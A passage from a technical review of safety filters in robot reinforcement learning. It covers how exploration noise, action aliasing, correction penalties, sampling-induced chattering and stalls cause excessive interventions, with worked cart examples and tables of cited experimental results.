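Noise would reduce the return even without a filter, because it keeps the cart from staying exactly where it should. To separate this loss from the filter's effect, suppose the reward falls with the squared distance from 0.95, with σ = 0.2 and ten updates a second. In a hypothetical cart with no filter or wall, noise alone gives a root-mean-square distance of 4.6 cm. With the filter, the distance is 6.5 cm when the policy aims at 0.95 and 2.1 cm when it aims at 1.069, so moving the aim point raises the return substantially during training. But the move makes the policy intended for deployment worse, because with the noise off the distance rises from zero to 5 cm.

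This is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues on the best achievable return, because the best policy for this cart has no noise and aims at 0.95, and the filter never changes its actions. The loss arises because the learner compares only noisy policies during training. The aim point that gives the highest return moves back to 0.95 if σ shrinks to zero during training and the learner keeps adjusting, but the aim point stays too far forward if σ stops shrinking at some positive value.

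The filter's effect on smoothness is less clear. In the cart calculation, it removes some of the jerkiness that the noise creates, reducing the typical step-to-step change in the executed command from 0.30 m/s to 0.20 m/s. But it could add jerkiness if it replaced every rejected command with a full stop, because a command just above the limit would then cause a sudden drop to zero. A filter can also produce chattering with a noise-free policy if the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

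In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured jerkiness on a quadrotor, using a filter that checks each command by planning a safe trajectory ahead. In simulation, the rate of change of the motor commands was 16.4 for policies trained without the filter, though this varied widely (standard deviation 17.0), and 9.4 for policies trained with it and a small penalty on corrections. On a real quadrotor, the rates were nearly the same, at 237.3 and 234.8, although the return rose from 263.5 to 314.2. Training through a filter therefore doesn't reliably make the motion smoother, even when it improves tracking.

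Noise near the boundary also makes the training data a poor guide to how the policy behaves without noise. With the aim at 0.95, the cart averages 0.893 during training and needs corrections on 40% of steps, but without noise it would stop at 0.95 and need none. That position is almost two standard deviations from the training average, so the critic has relatively little training data there. With the aim at 1.069, the training data instead understate how often the policy needs correcting. The cart averages 0.95 during training and needs corrections on 63% of steps, but without noise it ends up at the wall and needs them at every step.

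Luo and Ma describe a related problem with data. Their algorithm samples several actions from a noisy exploration policy and executes one that passes the safety check, or uses a safeguard policy if none does. If this happens too often, most of the data come from the safeguard policy and the algorithm explores little. They reduce this risk by making the exploration policy a noisy version of the safeguard policy.

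### Measurements of noise, interventions and return

There is little direct evidence for this account. Each experiment below covers only part of the mechanism, and none varies exploration noise behind a fixed barrier filter and reports both the intervention rate and the return.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) comes closest to testing noise level. It trains a simulated running robot with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is in danger, adds Gaussian noise to every action, and retrains the policy at each noise level. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

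| Standard deviation of added noise | Return | Falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The difference in return between no added noise and noise of 0.05 is within the variation between runs, but at 0.10 the return is 39% lower. Noise can therefore greatly reduce return in a system with safety interventions, though this result doesn't show that the interventions caused the loss. The noise also affected the recovery controller's actions, so recovery was less reliable and the robot fell more often. A barrier filter prevents this if the barrier and the model are sound, because it corrects the action after the noise is added.

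*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a policy takes a single action between −1 and 1 and the best actions are near −1. The paper fits two Gaussian policies by different methods and clips any action outside the range. The policy with a standard deviation of 0.105 puts 18.8% of its actions outside the range and earns an average reward of 0.383, while the other, with a standard deviation of 0.025, puts 3.3% outside and earns 0.703.

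The direction of the reward gap fits the account, but the two policies also have different means, −0.907 and −0.953. By the formula above, clipping shifts the average action of the wider policy by only about 0.011, much less than the 0.046 difference between the means. Most of the reward gap therefore probably comes from the policies' different means and spreads, not from the shift due to clipping.

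A similar problem occurs at fixed actuator limits in robotics. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard. The robot learned the task with a Beta distribution, which produces only actions within the limits, but not with a Gaussian. On the real robot, the Gaussian version failed in all six test conditions because it required excessive torque. According to the paper, a Gaussian policy increases its variance to find rewards, and the limits then bias it towards movements close to them. *SOMA* (2026), on a four-legged robot that moves objects, also used a Beta distribution because clipping actions concentrates probability at the limits and weakens learning there.

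Beta and Gaussian distributions differ in more than how they treat limits, so the skateboarding result doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Actuator limits are also fixed, while a barrier's limit tightens as the system approaches the boundary. The size of the skateboarding failure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a barrier filter.

In other experiments, policies also came to depend on the filter, as the cart that aims behind the wall does. In the navigation task of Yang and colleagues, a policy trained through the barrier filter, with no additional reward for safety, performed well with the filter but much worse without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested policies on a simulated quadrotor flying a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. Policies trained through the filter with the smallest penalty on corrections scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it.

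Noise may have contributed to this dependence, but the dependence could also have arisen without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the permitted region 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a policy tracking the path would have proposed unsafe commands even without noise. Training through a filter also does little to discourage proposals that the filter will correct anyway. Separating these explanations would require training with the same task, filter and learning algorithm at several noise levels, then testing each final policy without noise.

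### What the cart calculation leaves out

The cart's noise problem is unusually persistent because its steering gain and barrier gain are both 1 per second. With a barrier gain of 5, the limit rises faster than the mean command as the cart moves back, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 m/s at x = 0.95 to 0.45 m/s at x = 0.90. Corrections then become rarer as the cart drifts away from the wall, and it drifts less.

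The same mechanism applies when the cart has momentum, although the numbers differ. Suppose the cart's action is an acceleration, both stages of a high-order barrier have a gain of 2 per second, and the policy proposes 4(0.95 − x) − 4v + σε. The limit is 4(1 − x) − 4v, so the gap between the noise-free proposal and the limit is again constant, now at 0.2 m/s². With σ = 0.2 m/s², the filter corrects 16% of steps and the mean position is 0.946. With σ = 1 m/s², it corrects 42% and the mean position is 0.873. A noise level can therefore be interpreted only if the action's units and the gap to the limit are known.

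The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If the noise persists over several steps, the averages in this linear example stay the same, but corrections come in longer runs and the cart's position varies more. Model errors, delays and curved boundaries would change the averages as well.

Fixing σ may be the largest simplification. PPO and SAC usually learn the spread of their actions along with the mean, so a policy could reduce its noise near the wall instead of aiming behind it. SAC also rewards random actions, which discourages this reduction. The cart calculation can't predict which response training will produce, because that depends on how much training signal remains once the filter corrects most of the proposals.

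## Why training can leave the corrections in place

Exploration noise explains why a policy near the boundary triggers so many corrections, but not why it may keep outputting commands far beyond the limit. With a filter in place, a command slightly over the limit has the same result as one far over it, so the reward does not favor the smaller command.

### Action aliasing

In the earlier example, the robot is 0.5 m from a round obstacle, and the filter limits only its speed towards the obstacle, to 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes a higher speed towards it, the filter reduces that speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Proposals of 0.6, 1.5 and 5 m/s towards the obstacle, each with 0.3 m/s sideways, therefore all become the same velocity. The robot reaches the same next position and earns the same reward in all three cases.

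Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and show that it occurs with any convex set of permitted actions. Let u_b be an action on the boundary of the set, and let n be a vector that points out of the set at right angles to the boundary. Then

F(x, u_b + ζn) = u_b for every ζ > 0,

so every proposal along that line has the same expected return. Proposals with different sideways speeds still lead to different executed actions, so the policy can keep learning about that direction. At a corner of the permitted set, it loses that information too. At the tip of the wedge described earlier, the filter turns both (−1, 0) and (0, −1) into (0, 0), along with every velocity in a direction between them.

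Aliasing is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem that a perfect filter leaves the best achievable return unchanged. If the best permitted action is on the limit, a policy that proposes ten times the limit is also optimal, but the filter has to make a large correction at every step. If the best action is strictly inside the permitted set, that policy also loses return, and training may never move its proposals back inside the set.

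### A flat critic when the filter is in the environment

When the cart is at x = 0.8 and the gain is 1 per second, the filter limits its speed to 0.2 m/s. If executing a speed u has the value −(u − 0.1)², the best speed is 0.1 m/s. When the policy proposes 0.5 m/s, the cart moves at 0.2 m/s, which has a value of −0.01. Proposing 0.4 or 0.3 m/s gives the same result. A critic that has learned these values correctly therefore has zero slope above 0.2 m/s, and a deterministic policy that follows this slope keeps proposing 0.5 m/s. The filter keeps subtracting 0.3 m/s, and the cart keeps moving at 0.2 m/s, which is faster than the best speed.

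In practice, the critic is a neural network, which tends to round off the kink at 0.2 m/s, so some of the slope from the permitted side may extend past the limit. As Markgraf and colleagues note, an inaccurate critic can therefore reduce the problem. But its errors can also produce a slope in the wrong direction.

A policy that samples its actions gets some information even from an exact critic, because some of its proposals still fall below the limit. If the value changes linearly with the executed command, the average training signal is the unfiltered signal multiplied by the share of proposals that the filter leaves unchanged. That share is 16% when the policy's mean is one standard deviation beyond the limit, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. Exploration noise causes corrections, but it also gives the policy its only information about what lies inside the limit. The policy loses this information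 if the noise shrinks while its mean is still beyond the limit.

### Zero gradients when the filter is a policy layer

When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic isn't flat, because it evaluates only executed actions. At 0.2 m/s its slope is −2(0.2 − 0.1) = −0.2, which correctly indicates that the cart should slow down. But by the chain rule, the policy update multiplies this slope by the filter's derivative. The cart's filter computes min(u_prop, 0.2), whose derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. With a proposal of 0.5 m/s, the product is −0.2 × 0 = 0, so the policy doesn't change.

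With several action components and one active barrier constraint, differentiating the closed-form solution gives the matrix

∂u_exec/∂u_prop = I − L_g hᵀL_g h / ‖L_g h‖².

This matrix, the filter's Jacobian, is rank-deficient, meaning that changing the proposal in at least one direction does not change the output. For the robot near the obstacle, the matrix keeps the sideways part of the critic's slope and removes the part towards or away from the obstacle. At the tip of the wedge, where two constraints are active, it removes the whole slope.

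Changing the critic's accuracy can't fix this, so Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is a layer in the policy than when it is part of the environment. They illustrate the difference by training a critic for a single state of a simulated quadrotor and adjusting an action along the critic's slope for 50 steps. Without a filter, the action reaches the optimum. With the filter in the environment, it settles outside the permitted set, at a point that the filter would not map to the best permitted action. With the filter as a layer, it makes no progress at right angles to the boundary.

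*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021), by Jyun-Li Lin and colleagues, avoids using the filter's derivative. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which starts at a permitted action and moves part of the way towards the permitted action that would have the highest value if the critic's slope stayed constant. The search stays inside the permitted set, so the policy update doesn't depend on how the filter corrects actions outside it.

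Aliasing doesn't always leave corrections in place. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the corrections fell to zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows three training episodes of a drifting vehicle, in which the filter changes the planned curvature heavily at first, then less, and finally only a little. Three episodes can only illustrate a trend. In the first episode, the vehicle drifted so far off its path that the episode ended early, even with the filter on, so good plans still received more reward than bad ones.

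### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r_penalised = r − w‖u_prop − u_exec‖².

With a limit of 0.2 m/s, a proposal of 0.5 m/s now receives a penalty of 0.09w and a proposal of 0.4 m/s receives 0.04w, so the critic learns a slope that leads the policy back to the limit. A fixed penalty for every correction would not provide this slope, because both proposals would receive the same penalty. The critic also predicts future penalties, so the policy can learn to avoid states in which it would need corrections later.

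In principle, this penalty need not reduce the return. Replacing each action that any deterministic policy proposes with the action the filter would execute gives a new policy that follows the same trajectory, earns the same task reward and incurs no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an optimal policy never to propose an action that needs correcting, but they note that this isn't guaranteed in practice.

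The argument fails for a policy with exploration noise, because such a policy can reduce its penalties only by moving its mean away from the limit. The table gives calculated, not experimental, values for the size of this effect on the cart from the previous section, with noise of σ = 0.2 m/s, a gain of 1 per second and ten updates a second. The task reward at each step is minus the squared distance from x = 0.95, and the policy uses the aim point that gives the highest average penalised reward.

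| Penalty weight w | Best aim point during training | Steps corrected, with noise | Mean position, with noise | Final position, without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.08 | 66% | 0.955 | approaches 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 55% | 0.933 | approaches 1 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 36% | 0.878 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 15% | 0.775 | 0.79 |

A weight of 10 makes the cart stop 16 cm short of the best position once the noise is off. The filter never intervenes there, so a log of interventions would not show the shortfall. A weight of about 0.64 would make the policy aim at exactly 0.95, but one can calculate that weight only because the best position is already known. The weight also depends on the noise level and the scale of the reward.

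### Penalties for a policy layer

A reward penalty doesn't solve the zero-gradient problem, because the Jacobian still removes part of the critic's gradient. The policy update has to include the correction in another way. One option is the per-sample loss, which adds w‖policy(x) − F(x, policy(x))‖² directly to the policy network's loss.

This loss moves the proposal towards the limit but not past it. If each update removes 10% of the excess, a proposal of 0.5 m/s falls to 0.2015 m/s after 50 updates. That is still above the limit, so the filter's derivative is still zero and the policy never learns that 0.1 m/s is better. In a real network, updates for other states may push the proposal below the limit. The loss also leaves out later corrections, so it does not penalize a command more for leading to ten further corrections than for leading to none.

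Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This is a second network, Q_pen, which takes the proposed action and predicts the discounted sum of current and future penalties. Its training target is

w‖u_prop − u_exec‖² + γQ_pen(x_next, u_prop,next).

The policy update raises the ordinary critic's value and lowers the penalty critic's. The penalty critic's gradient doesn't pass through the filter, so the filter's Jacobian can't remove it. If commands close to the limit tend to require corrections later, this gradient is also nonzero inside the permitted set and can push the policy into the interior. As with a reward penalty, it can push the policy too far in.

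### Results on four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies on the same four tasks as the two placements. A pendulum had to balance upright, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to hold its position. In the navigation task, a point mass had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the energy task, a controller set the power of a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature near a target while limiting electricity costs. They used penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds.

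The table gives TD3's mean return and mean number of interventions per episode. The results for each remedy are from the weight with the highest mean return.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Layer, no remedy | Layer, per-sample loss | Layer, penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0.0 | −13.2 / 0.0 | −10.5 / 4.1 | −8.1 / 1.3 | −7.5 / 16.5 |
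| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194 | −42.8 / 46 | −66.3 / 200 | −49.3 / 193 | −44.3 / 135 |
| Navigation | −34.2 / 84 | −32.7 / 80 | −51.3 / 82 | −26.1 / 44 | −31.0 / 43 |
| Energy | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −26.5 / 23 | −13.6 / 16 | −12.6 / 12 |

Both layer remedies fixed the convergence failures mentioned earlier, as expected if zero gradients were the cause. The quadrotor results also fit the claim that the per-sample loss brings proposed actions only as far as the boundary. The loss raised the return by 17 points, but the filter still intervened 193 times per episode.

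Choosing the best weight afterwards favours the layer, because its two remedies give eight results to choose from, while the reward penalty gives four. The results also vary a lot. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty's gain of 6.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The layer added the most computing time on the quadrotor and energy tasks.

Fewer interventions sometimes came with a lower return. On the energy task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The pendulum policy hardly ever triggered the filter even without a penalty, yet a penalty weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. Penalties for noisy proposals during training could explain the lower returns, as in the cart calculation, but the experiments didn't test this.

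For A2C, the placements need no separate columns because they are equivalent. The weight is again the one with the highest mean return.

| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Per-sample loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −177.1 / 170 | −24.6 / 0.5 | −7.1 / 12 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 / 200 | −50.3 / 64 | −58.6 / 198 |
| Navigation | −19.5 / 57 | −22.0 / 66 | −24.8 / 44 |
| Energy | −14.1 / 17 | −13.4 / 2 | not usable |

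(The paper's per-sample results for the energy task repeat the TD3 figures digit for digit, apparently by mistake.)

On the pendulum task, the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Without a remedy, TD3 almost never needed the filter at test time, while A2C triggered it 170 times per episode and failed at the task. With a reward penalty, A2C's return had a mean of −24.6 and a standard deviation of 40.6. Returns on this task can't be positive, so a minority of very poor episodes must account for much of that average.

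On the navigation task, every remedy reduced A2C's return, and the loss was slight only at the smallest weight. With a reward penalty of weight 2, the return fell to −56.1 and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode. Interventions can rise despite the penalty because it depends on the size of corrections, not their number. A policy could incur very little penalty by hovering near an obstacle with tiny corrections and never reaching the goal, but Markgraf and colleagues don't report what these policies did. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance and to A2C's already strong return without a remedy. The shortest safe path in this task runs close to the obstacles, so a penalty on corrections conflicts most with the reward there.

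### Training a drone with a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the same kind of penalty with a predictive filter instead of a CBF. In simulation, the filter plans 20 steps ahead. They tested three changes to training with PPO, separately and together: filtering the actions, penalising the squared correction, and starting every episode from a state that the filter can certify as safe.

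Filtering reduced violations during training to nearly zero. Safe starting states sped up learning and raised the final return, and the penalty made the commands smoother. All three together gave the highest return. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. However, a training step with all three changes took about five times as long, so the saving matters mainly when experience is hard to collect, as on a real machine. According to the paper, a CBF filter could be much faster.

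They then varied the penalty weight, with five training runs per setting. The final column is their measure of jerkiness and chattering.

| Training in simulation | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
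| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

When the weight rises from 1 to 10, the return without the filter rises from 31.2 to 210.7, while the return with it hardly changes. Aliasing would produce this pattern. With a small weight, the policy's actions can be almost useless on their own, because the filter corrects them with little loss of return. A large weight makes the policy choose actions close to what the drone should do. At a weight of 100, the return with the filter is 12 points lower than at 1. This may result from excessive caution, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviations, which are about 14. Every policy still violated the constraints when flown without the filter.

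The advantage over a well-chosen violation penalty is small. A policy trained without the filter, with a penalty of 0.1 per violation, came within 4 points of the best result and had smoother commands. On a real drone, with five flights per setting, a violation penalty of 1 gave a return of 311.7 and a rate of change of 143.8, while the best filtered policy had a return of 316.1 and a rate of change of 199.9. Raising the filtered policy's correction weight from 1 to 10 reduced the rate to 154.0 and the return to 305.5. The strongest case for training with this filter is therefore faster learning with far fewer violations, not better final flying. In simulation, policies with the violation penalty of 0.1 broke a constraint on 67% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for policies with all three changes.

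### Penalties and information about the constraint

A penalty shows that a proposal was excessive, but the policy also needs inputs that show where the limit is. For the cart, the position is enough. A humanoid robot that cannot observe an obstacle receives the same inputs whether the obstacle is to the left or right of its hand, so no penalty can teach it which way to move. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, using a CBF filter on two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid follow recorded or generated motions.

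They fine-tuned each policy with the filter on, adding penalties, information about the constraint with the smallest barrier value, or both. The information consists of h, its rate of change, and the barrier condition written in terms of the policy's own action. The penalties cover corrections, proposals that break the barrier condition, and slack. The slack penalty is needed because the filter may respond to a worse proposal by relaxing the condition further instead of correcting more. The table gives the simulated results for TWIST2, averaged over three training runs.

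| Fine-tuning with the filter on | Time in violation | Size of corrections (rad) | Tracking error (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 19.3% | 0.458 | 3.77 |
| Penalties | 15.5% | 0.343 | 5.45 |
| Constraint information | 5.0% | 0.251 | 3.54 |
| Both | 1.7% | 0.188 | 4.33 |

Penalties alone reduced corrections by a quarter but made tracking 45% worse, the side effect that the cart calculation predicts. Information alone reduced corrections by almost half and slightly improved tracking. SONIC showed the same ordering for violations and corrections, but the differences were much smaller.

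Giving the policy more information reduced the corrections even though the reward still didn't penalise large ones. Aliasing doesn't prevent this, because it removes the training signal only between proposals that lead to the same executed action. A robot that can anticipate an obstacle may find a different movement that happens to need less correction, and the ordinary reward favours that movement because it tracks the motion better. Some of the persistent corrections in this experiment therefore came from what the policy couldn't observe, and a larger penalty would have been the wrong remedy for them.

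## Finding out what is causing the corrections

Different causes of over-correction need different remedies. A penalty on corrections helps if the policy proposes excessive actions because of aliasing. If the gain is too low, the same penalty only trains the policy to stay within a limit stricter than the constraint. Corrections can also come from the sampling rate, from a policy and a filter that cancel each other out, or from small corrections that make larger ones necessary later. These causes leave different patterns in the logs, and a few simple tests can distinguish causes whose patterns look alike.

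### What to log

The log should contain the state, the proposed and executed actions, the policy's mean action before noise, h, L_g h and any slack at every control step. One can then run the filter on the mean actions and count how many corrections would have remained in the visited states without noise.

The intervention rate needs a tolerance, because a numerical solver may slightly change an action that was already permitted. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) counts a correction only if it is at least 10% of the executed action. Near a wall, dividing by the executed action exaggerates small corrections. If the cart is at x = 0.99 and the filter reduces a proposed 0.02 m/s to 0.01 m/s, the correction is 100% of the executed action but only 50% of the proposed one. It is usually more informative to divide by the proposed action,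 or by the largest action the system can execute if proposals are often close to zero.

The rate can also rise while the corrections become gentler. On a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared an ordinary predictive filter with one that also counted corrections over the next ten steps. The number of corrections rose from 76 to 194 out of 497 steps, but their overall size (the root of the summed squares) fell by 31% and the largest one fell from 0.46 m to 0.30 m. (The action was a target position, so its unit is metres.)

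The value of h at each correction shows how close to the boundary the filter acts. Corrections at large h suggest a low gain, while a cluster at one positive value suggests a robust margin, which holds the system at h = ρ/γ. Noise, sampling problems and stalls mostly produce corrections close to the boundary. With a high-order barrier, ψ₁ is also worth logging, because a system moving quickly toward the boundary can need braking while h is still large.

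To detect chattering, one can count how often the executed action changes sign between steps. A drone's thrust is always upward and never changes sign, so one can instead count how often it switches between increasing and decreasing. Noise also causes reversals, but those appear in the proposed actions too, so reversals that appear only in the executed actions come from the filter.

A final test is to compare the return with the filter on and off, in simulation and from the same starting states. A higher return without the filter is evidence of over-correction only if the policy also satisfies the constraint without it. A much lower return without the filter means the policy has come to depend on it, which matters most to designers who remove the filter at deployment, as Yang and colleagues do.

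### A gain that is too low

Suppose the cart's policy proposes the smaller of 0.5 m/s and 5(0.95 − x), so the cart approaches at 0.5 m/s and slows down in time to stop at x = 0.95. This policy never endangers the cart, but with a gain of 1 per second and ten updates a second, the filter still corrects about 20 steps in a row, between x = 0.5 and x = 0.94, and delays the cart by about a second. In the log, these corrections start half a metre from the wall, all have the same sign, and occur even without noise. With a gain of 5, the filter makes no corrections.

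Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, measured the effect of the gain on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. Their planner searches for a path through a compressed description of the arm's positions learned by a neural network, and a learned barrier corrects any step that reduces h too much. Their α, which is γ in the discrete condition, is the largest share of h that one step may use up. They ran 500 trials per setting with one fixed obstacle, and a separate geometric simulator checked every path for collisions.

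| α | Steps corrected | Reached the target | No collision | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.20 | 37.9% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 0.30 | 31.7% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| 1.00 | 19.7% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

At α = 0, no step may reduce h, and most failures are paths that never reach the target, whereas at α = 1 almost all failures are collisions. Seeing this difference requires recording the two kinds of failure separately, because either kind could produce a success rate of about 50%.

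Raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 roughly halved the share of corrected steps, from 67% to 34%, while the success rate stayed between 74.0% and 75.6%. That range is smaller than the sampling error of about two points, so the best setting, α = 0.20, is hardly better than its neighbours.

A valid barrier with an exact discrete condition is safe for any γ up to 1, so the collisions at high α wouldn't occur with one. Ravula and Ramesh attribute them to large steps that break the straight-line approximation behind the correction. So if violations appear when the gain is raised, the low gain was probably compensating for an error in the barrier or the model, and that error needs to be fixed first. The experiment filtered a planner's steps rather than a reinforcement-learning policy's actions, so its best α can't be used directly elsewhere.

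### Chattering from sampling

A filter that uses the continuous-time condition can chatter because it holds each action for a whole time step, Δt. The simplest case is a gain above 1/Δt. Suppose the cart's limit is a painted line, the gain is 15 per second, the time step is 0.1 s, and the policy keeps proposing 0.5 m/s. From 4 cm before the line, the cart moves to 1 cm past it, then 0.5 cm before it, then 0.25 cm past it, so its velocity changes sign at every step.

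Chattering can also occur at a low gain if L_g h is close to zero. When the proposed action misses the barrier condition by |s|, the closed form gives a correction of size |s|/‖L_g h‖, which becomes very large as L_g h shrinks. Where L_g h is exactly zero inside the safe set, the filter may accept any proposed action and hold it until the next update.

For example, suppose the cart's action is an acceleration and the designer picks h = 1 − x² − v². Then L_g h = −2v, which is zero whenever the cart stands still. Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = 0.95, with a gain of 1 per second and ten updates a second. The policy keeps proposing 2 m/s² towards the wall. The filter accepts the first proposal because v = 0. A tenth of a second later the cart is moving at 0.2 m/s, and the filter replaces the proposal with braking at 0.86 m/s². It keeps braking until the cart is moving slowly backwards,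 and then accepts 2 m/s² again. The cart crosses the wall's position after 0.6 s, although every action met the condition when the filter chose it.

Shorter steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. In this example, the alternation begins when h falls below roughly Δt/α, which is 0.1 with steps of 0.1 s and 0.01 with steps of 0.01 s. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of a similar system with an elliptical safe set at 1,000 updates a second. The policy proposed a constant −0.1, but the executed action swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

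They found the same behaviour on a real drone, where the filter had to stop the drone from descending to the floor. The policy constantly proposed a thrust of 95% of the drone's weight, slightly too little to hover. The executed thrust swung rapidly between 86% and 137% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set. In a log, this cause appears as large corrections of alternating sign at states where ‖L_g h‖ is small.

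Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies. One adds a term to the filter's objective that pulls the action towards a known safe backup action when L_g h is small:

½‖u − u_prop‖² + r/(2‖L_g h‖²) · ‖u − u_backup‖².

On the drone, the remaining swings in thrust ranged from 0.16% below hovering thrust to 2% above it, and the drone stayed in the safe set. The backup policy must be able to move the system away from states with a small L_g h, or it will stay in control indefinitely. The added term also changes actions that the barrier condition permits. Minimising the objective without the condition gives a weighted average of the two actions, in which the backup's share is r/(r + ‖L_g h‖²), so a large r also causes over-correction.

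Another remedy is to shift or rotate the safe set so that L_g h is zero only where the policy is already safe. Rotating the ellipse by 30 degrees stopped the chattering in simulation and on the drone. But the rotated function may no longer be a valid barrier, so the designer has to check it again.

The third remedy replaces the ellipse with several flat boundaries, chosen so that L_g h is never zero for any of them. Five such boundaries stopped the drone's chattering. The drone briefly left the new safe set but stayed inside the original one. The new set excludes a large part of the original, which can itself lead to needless corrections. For the cart, the function 2(1 − x) − v from the high-order barrier already avoids a zero L_g h, since its L_g h is always −1. With both gains at 2 per second, the high-order filter would have cut the first proposal from 2 m/s² to 0.2 m/s².

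### Stalling

A filtered system can also stop short of its goal because the filter cancels the policy's entire command. Suppose a robot in the plane has to pass a round obstacle of radius 1 m to reach a goal 2 m behind the obstacle's centre. The policy steers straight for the goal, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If the robot approaches exactly along the line through the obstacle's centre and the goal, the commanded velocity points straight into the obstacle. It has no sideways component for the filter to leave unchanged, so the robot stops and stays there.

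In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium and prove that it always lies on the boundary. While the filter is correcting, the barrier condition holds with equality, so ḣ = −αh. At rest ḣ = 0, so h must also be 0. They also show that the resting points don't depend on the gain or on which valid barrier function describes the safe set, so raising the gain doesn't remove them. The proof assumes continuous time and no robust margin. With a margin, the robot would rest at a small positive h, and someone could mistake a stall for a margin problem.

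In the example, a small disturbance moves the robot off the resting point. If the robot touches the obstacle half a degree off the line, it slides round to the obstacle's side in under 3 seconds. Exploration noise provides the same kind of disturbance, so the stall might never appear in training and then appear at deployment, when the noise is off.

If the policy corrects sideways distance from the line more than three times as strongly as it drives forward, the robot instead slides back to the resting point after a disturbance. At a ratio of four to one, it gets stuck from any point on the obstacle's surface within about 48 degrees of the line, and normal amounts of noise won't free it.

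Chen and colleagues remove stable resting points of this kind by training the policy together with the filter. Their policy is linear, and they adjust how strongly it corrects each distance, along with the barrier gain and the weights that determine which permitted action counts as nearest. They minimize the squared distance from the goal, both during and at the end of simulated runs from 512 random starts per update. A constraint keeps the unfiltered policy stable throughout training. Since changing the gain can't remove a resting point, the improvement has to come mainly from the policy and the weights.

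They tested the method on a robot in the plane that follows velocity commands exactly:

| Setting | Resting points before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a circle | One stable, one unstable | None observed |
| Around one round obstacle | One stable | Apparently one unstable |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

For the single obstacle, one unstable resting point is the best possible result with a linear policy. After training, every sampled run reached the goal without leaving the safe set. The classification after training is based on plotted paths, so it could have missed a small region from which the robot gets stuck. The results don't show that the method works for neural-network policies or systems with momentum.

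The policy and filter together can also produce a limit cycle, in which the system repeats the same loop forever. The filter deflects the system at the boundary, and the policy later returns it to the same place at the same speed. Mestres and colleagues show that suitable filter parameters rule out such cycles for systems with two state variables. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which a filtered linear system reaches its goal, stalls or moves away without bound. A stall appears in a log as a constant nonzero correction while the system stands still. A limit cycle appears as a longer, repeating pattern of corrections, and its period in seconds stays about the same when the time step changes, unlike the period of chattering caused by sampling.

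### Small corrections that lead to larger ones

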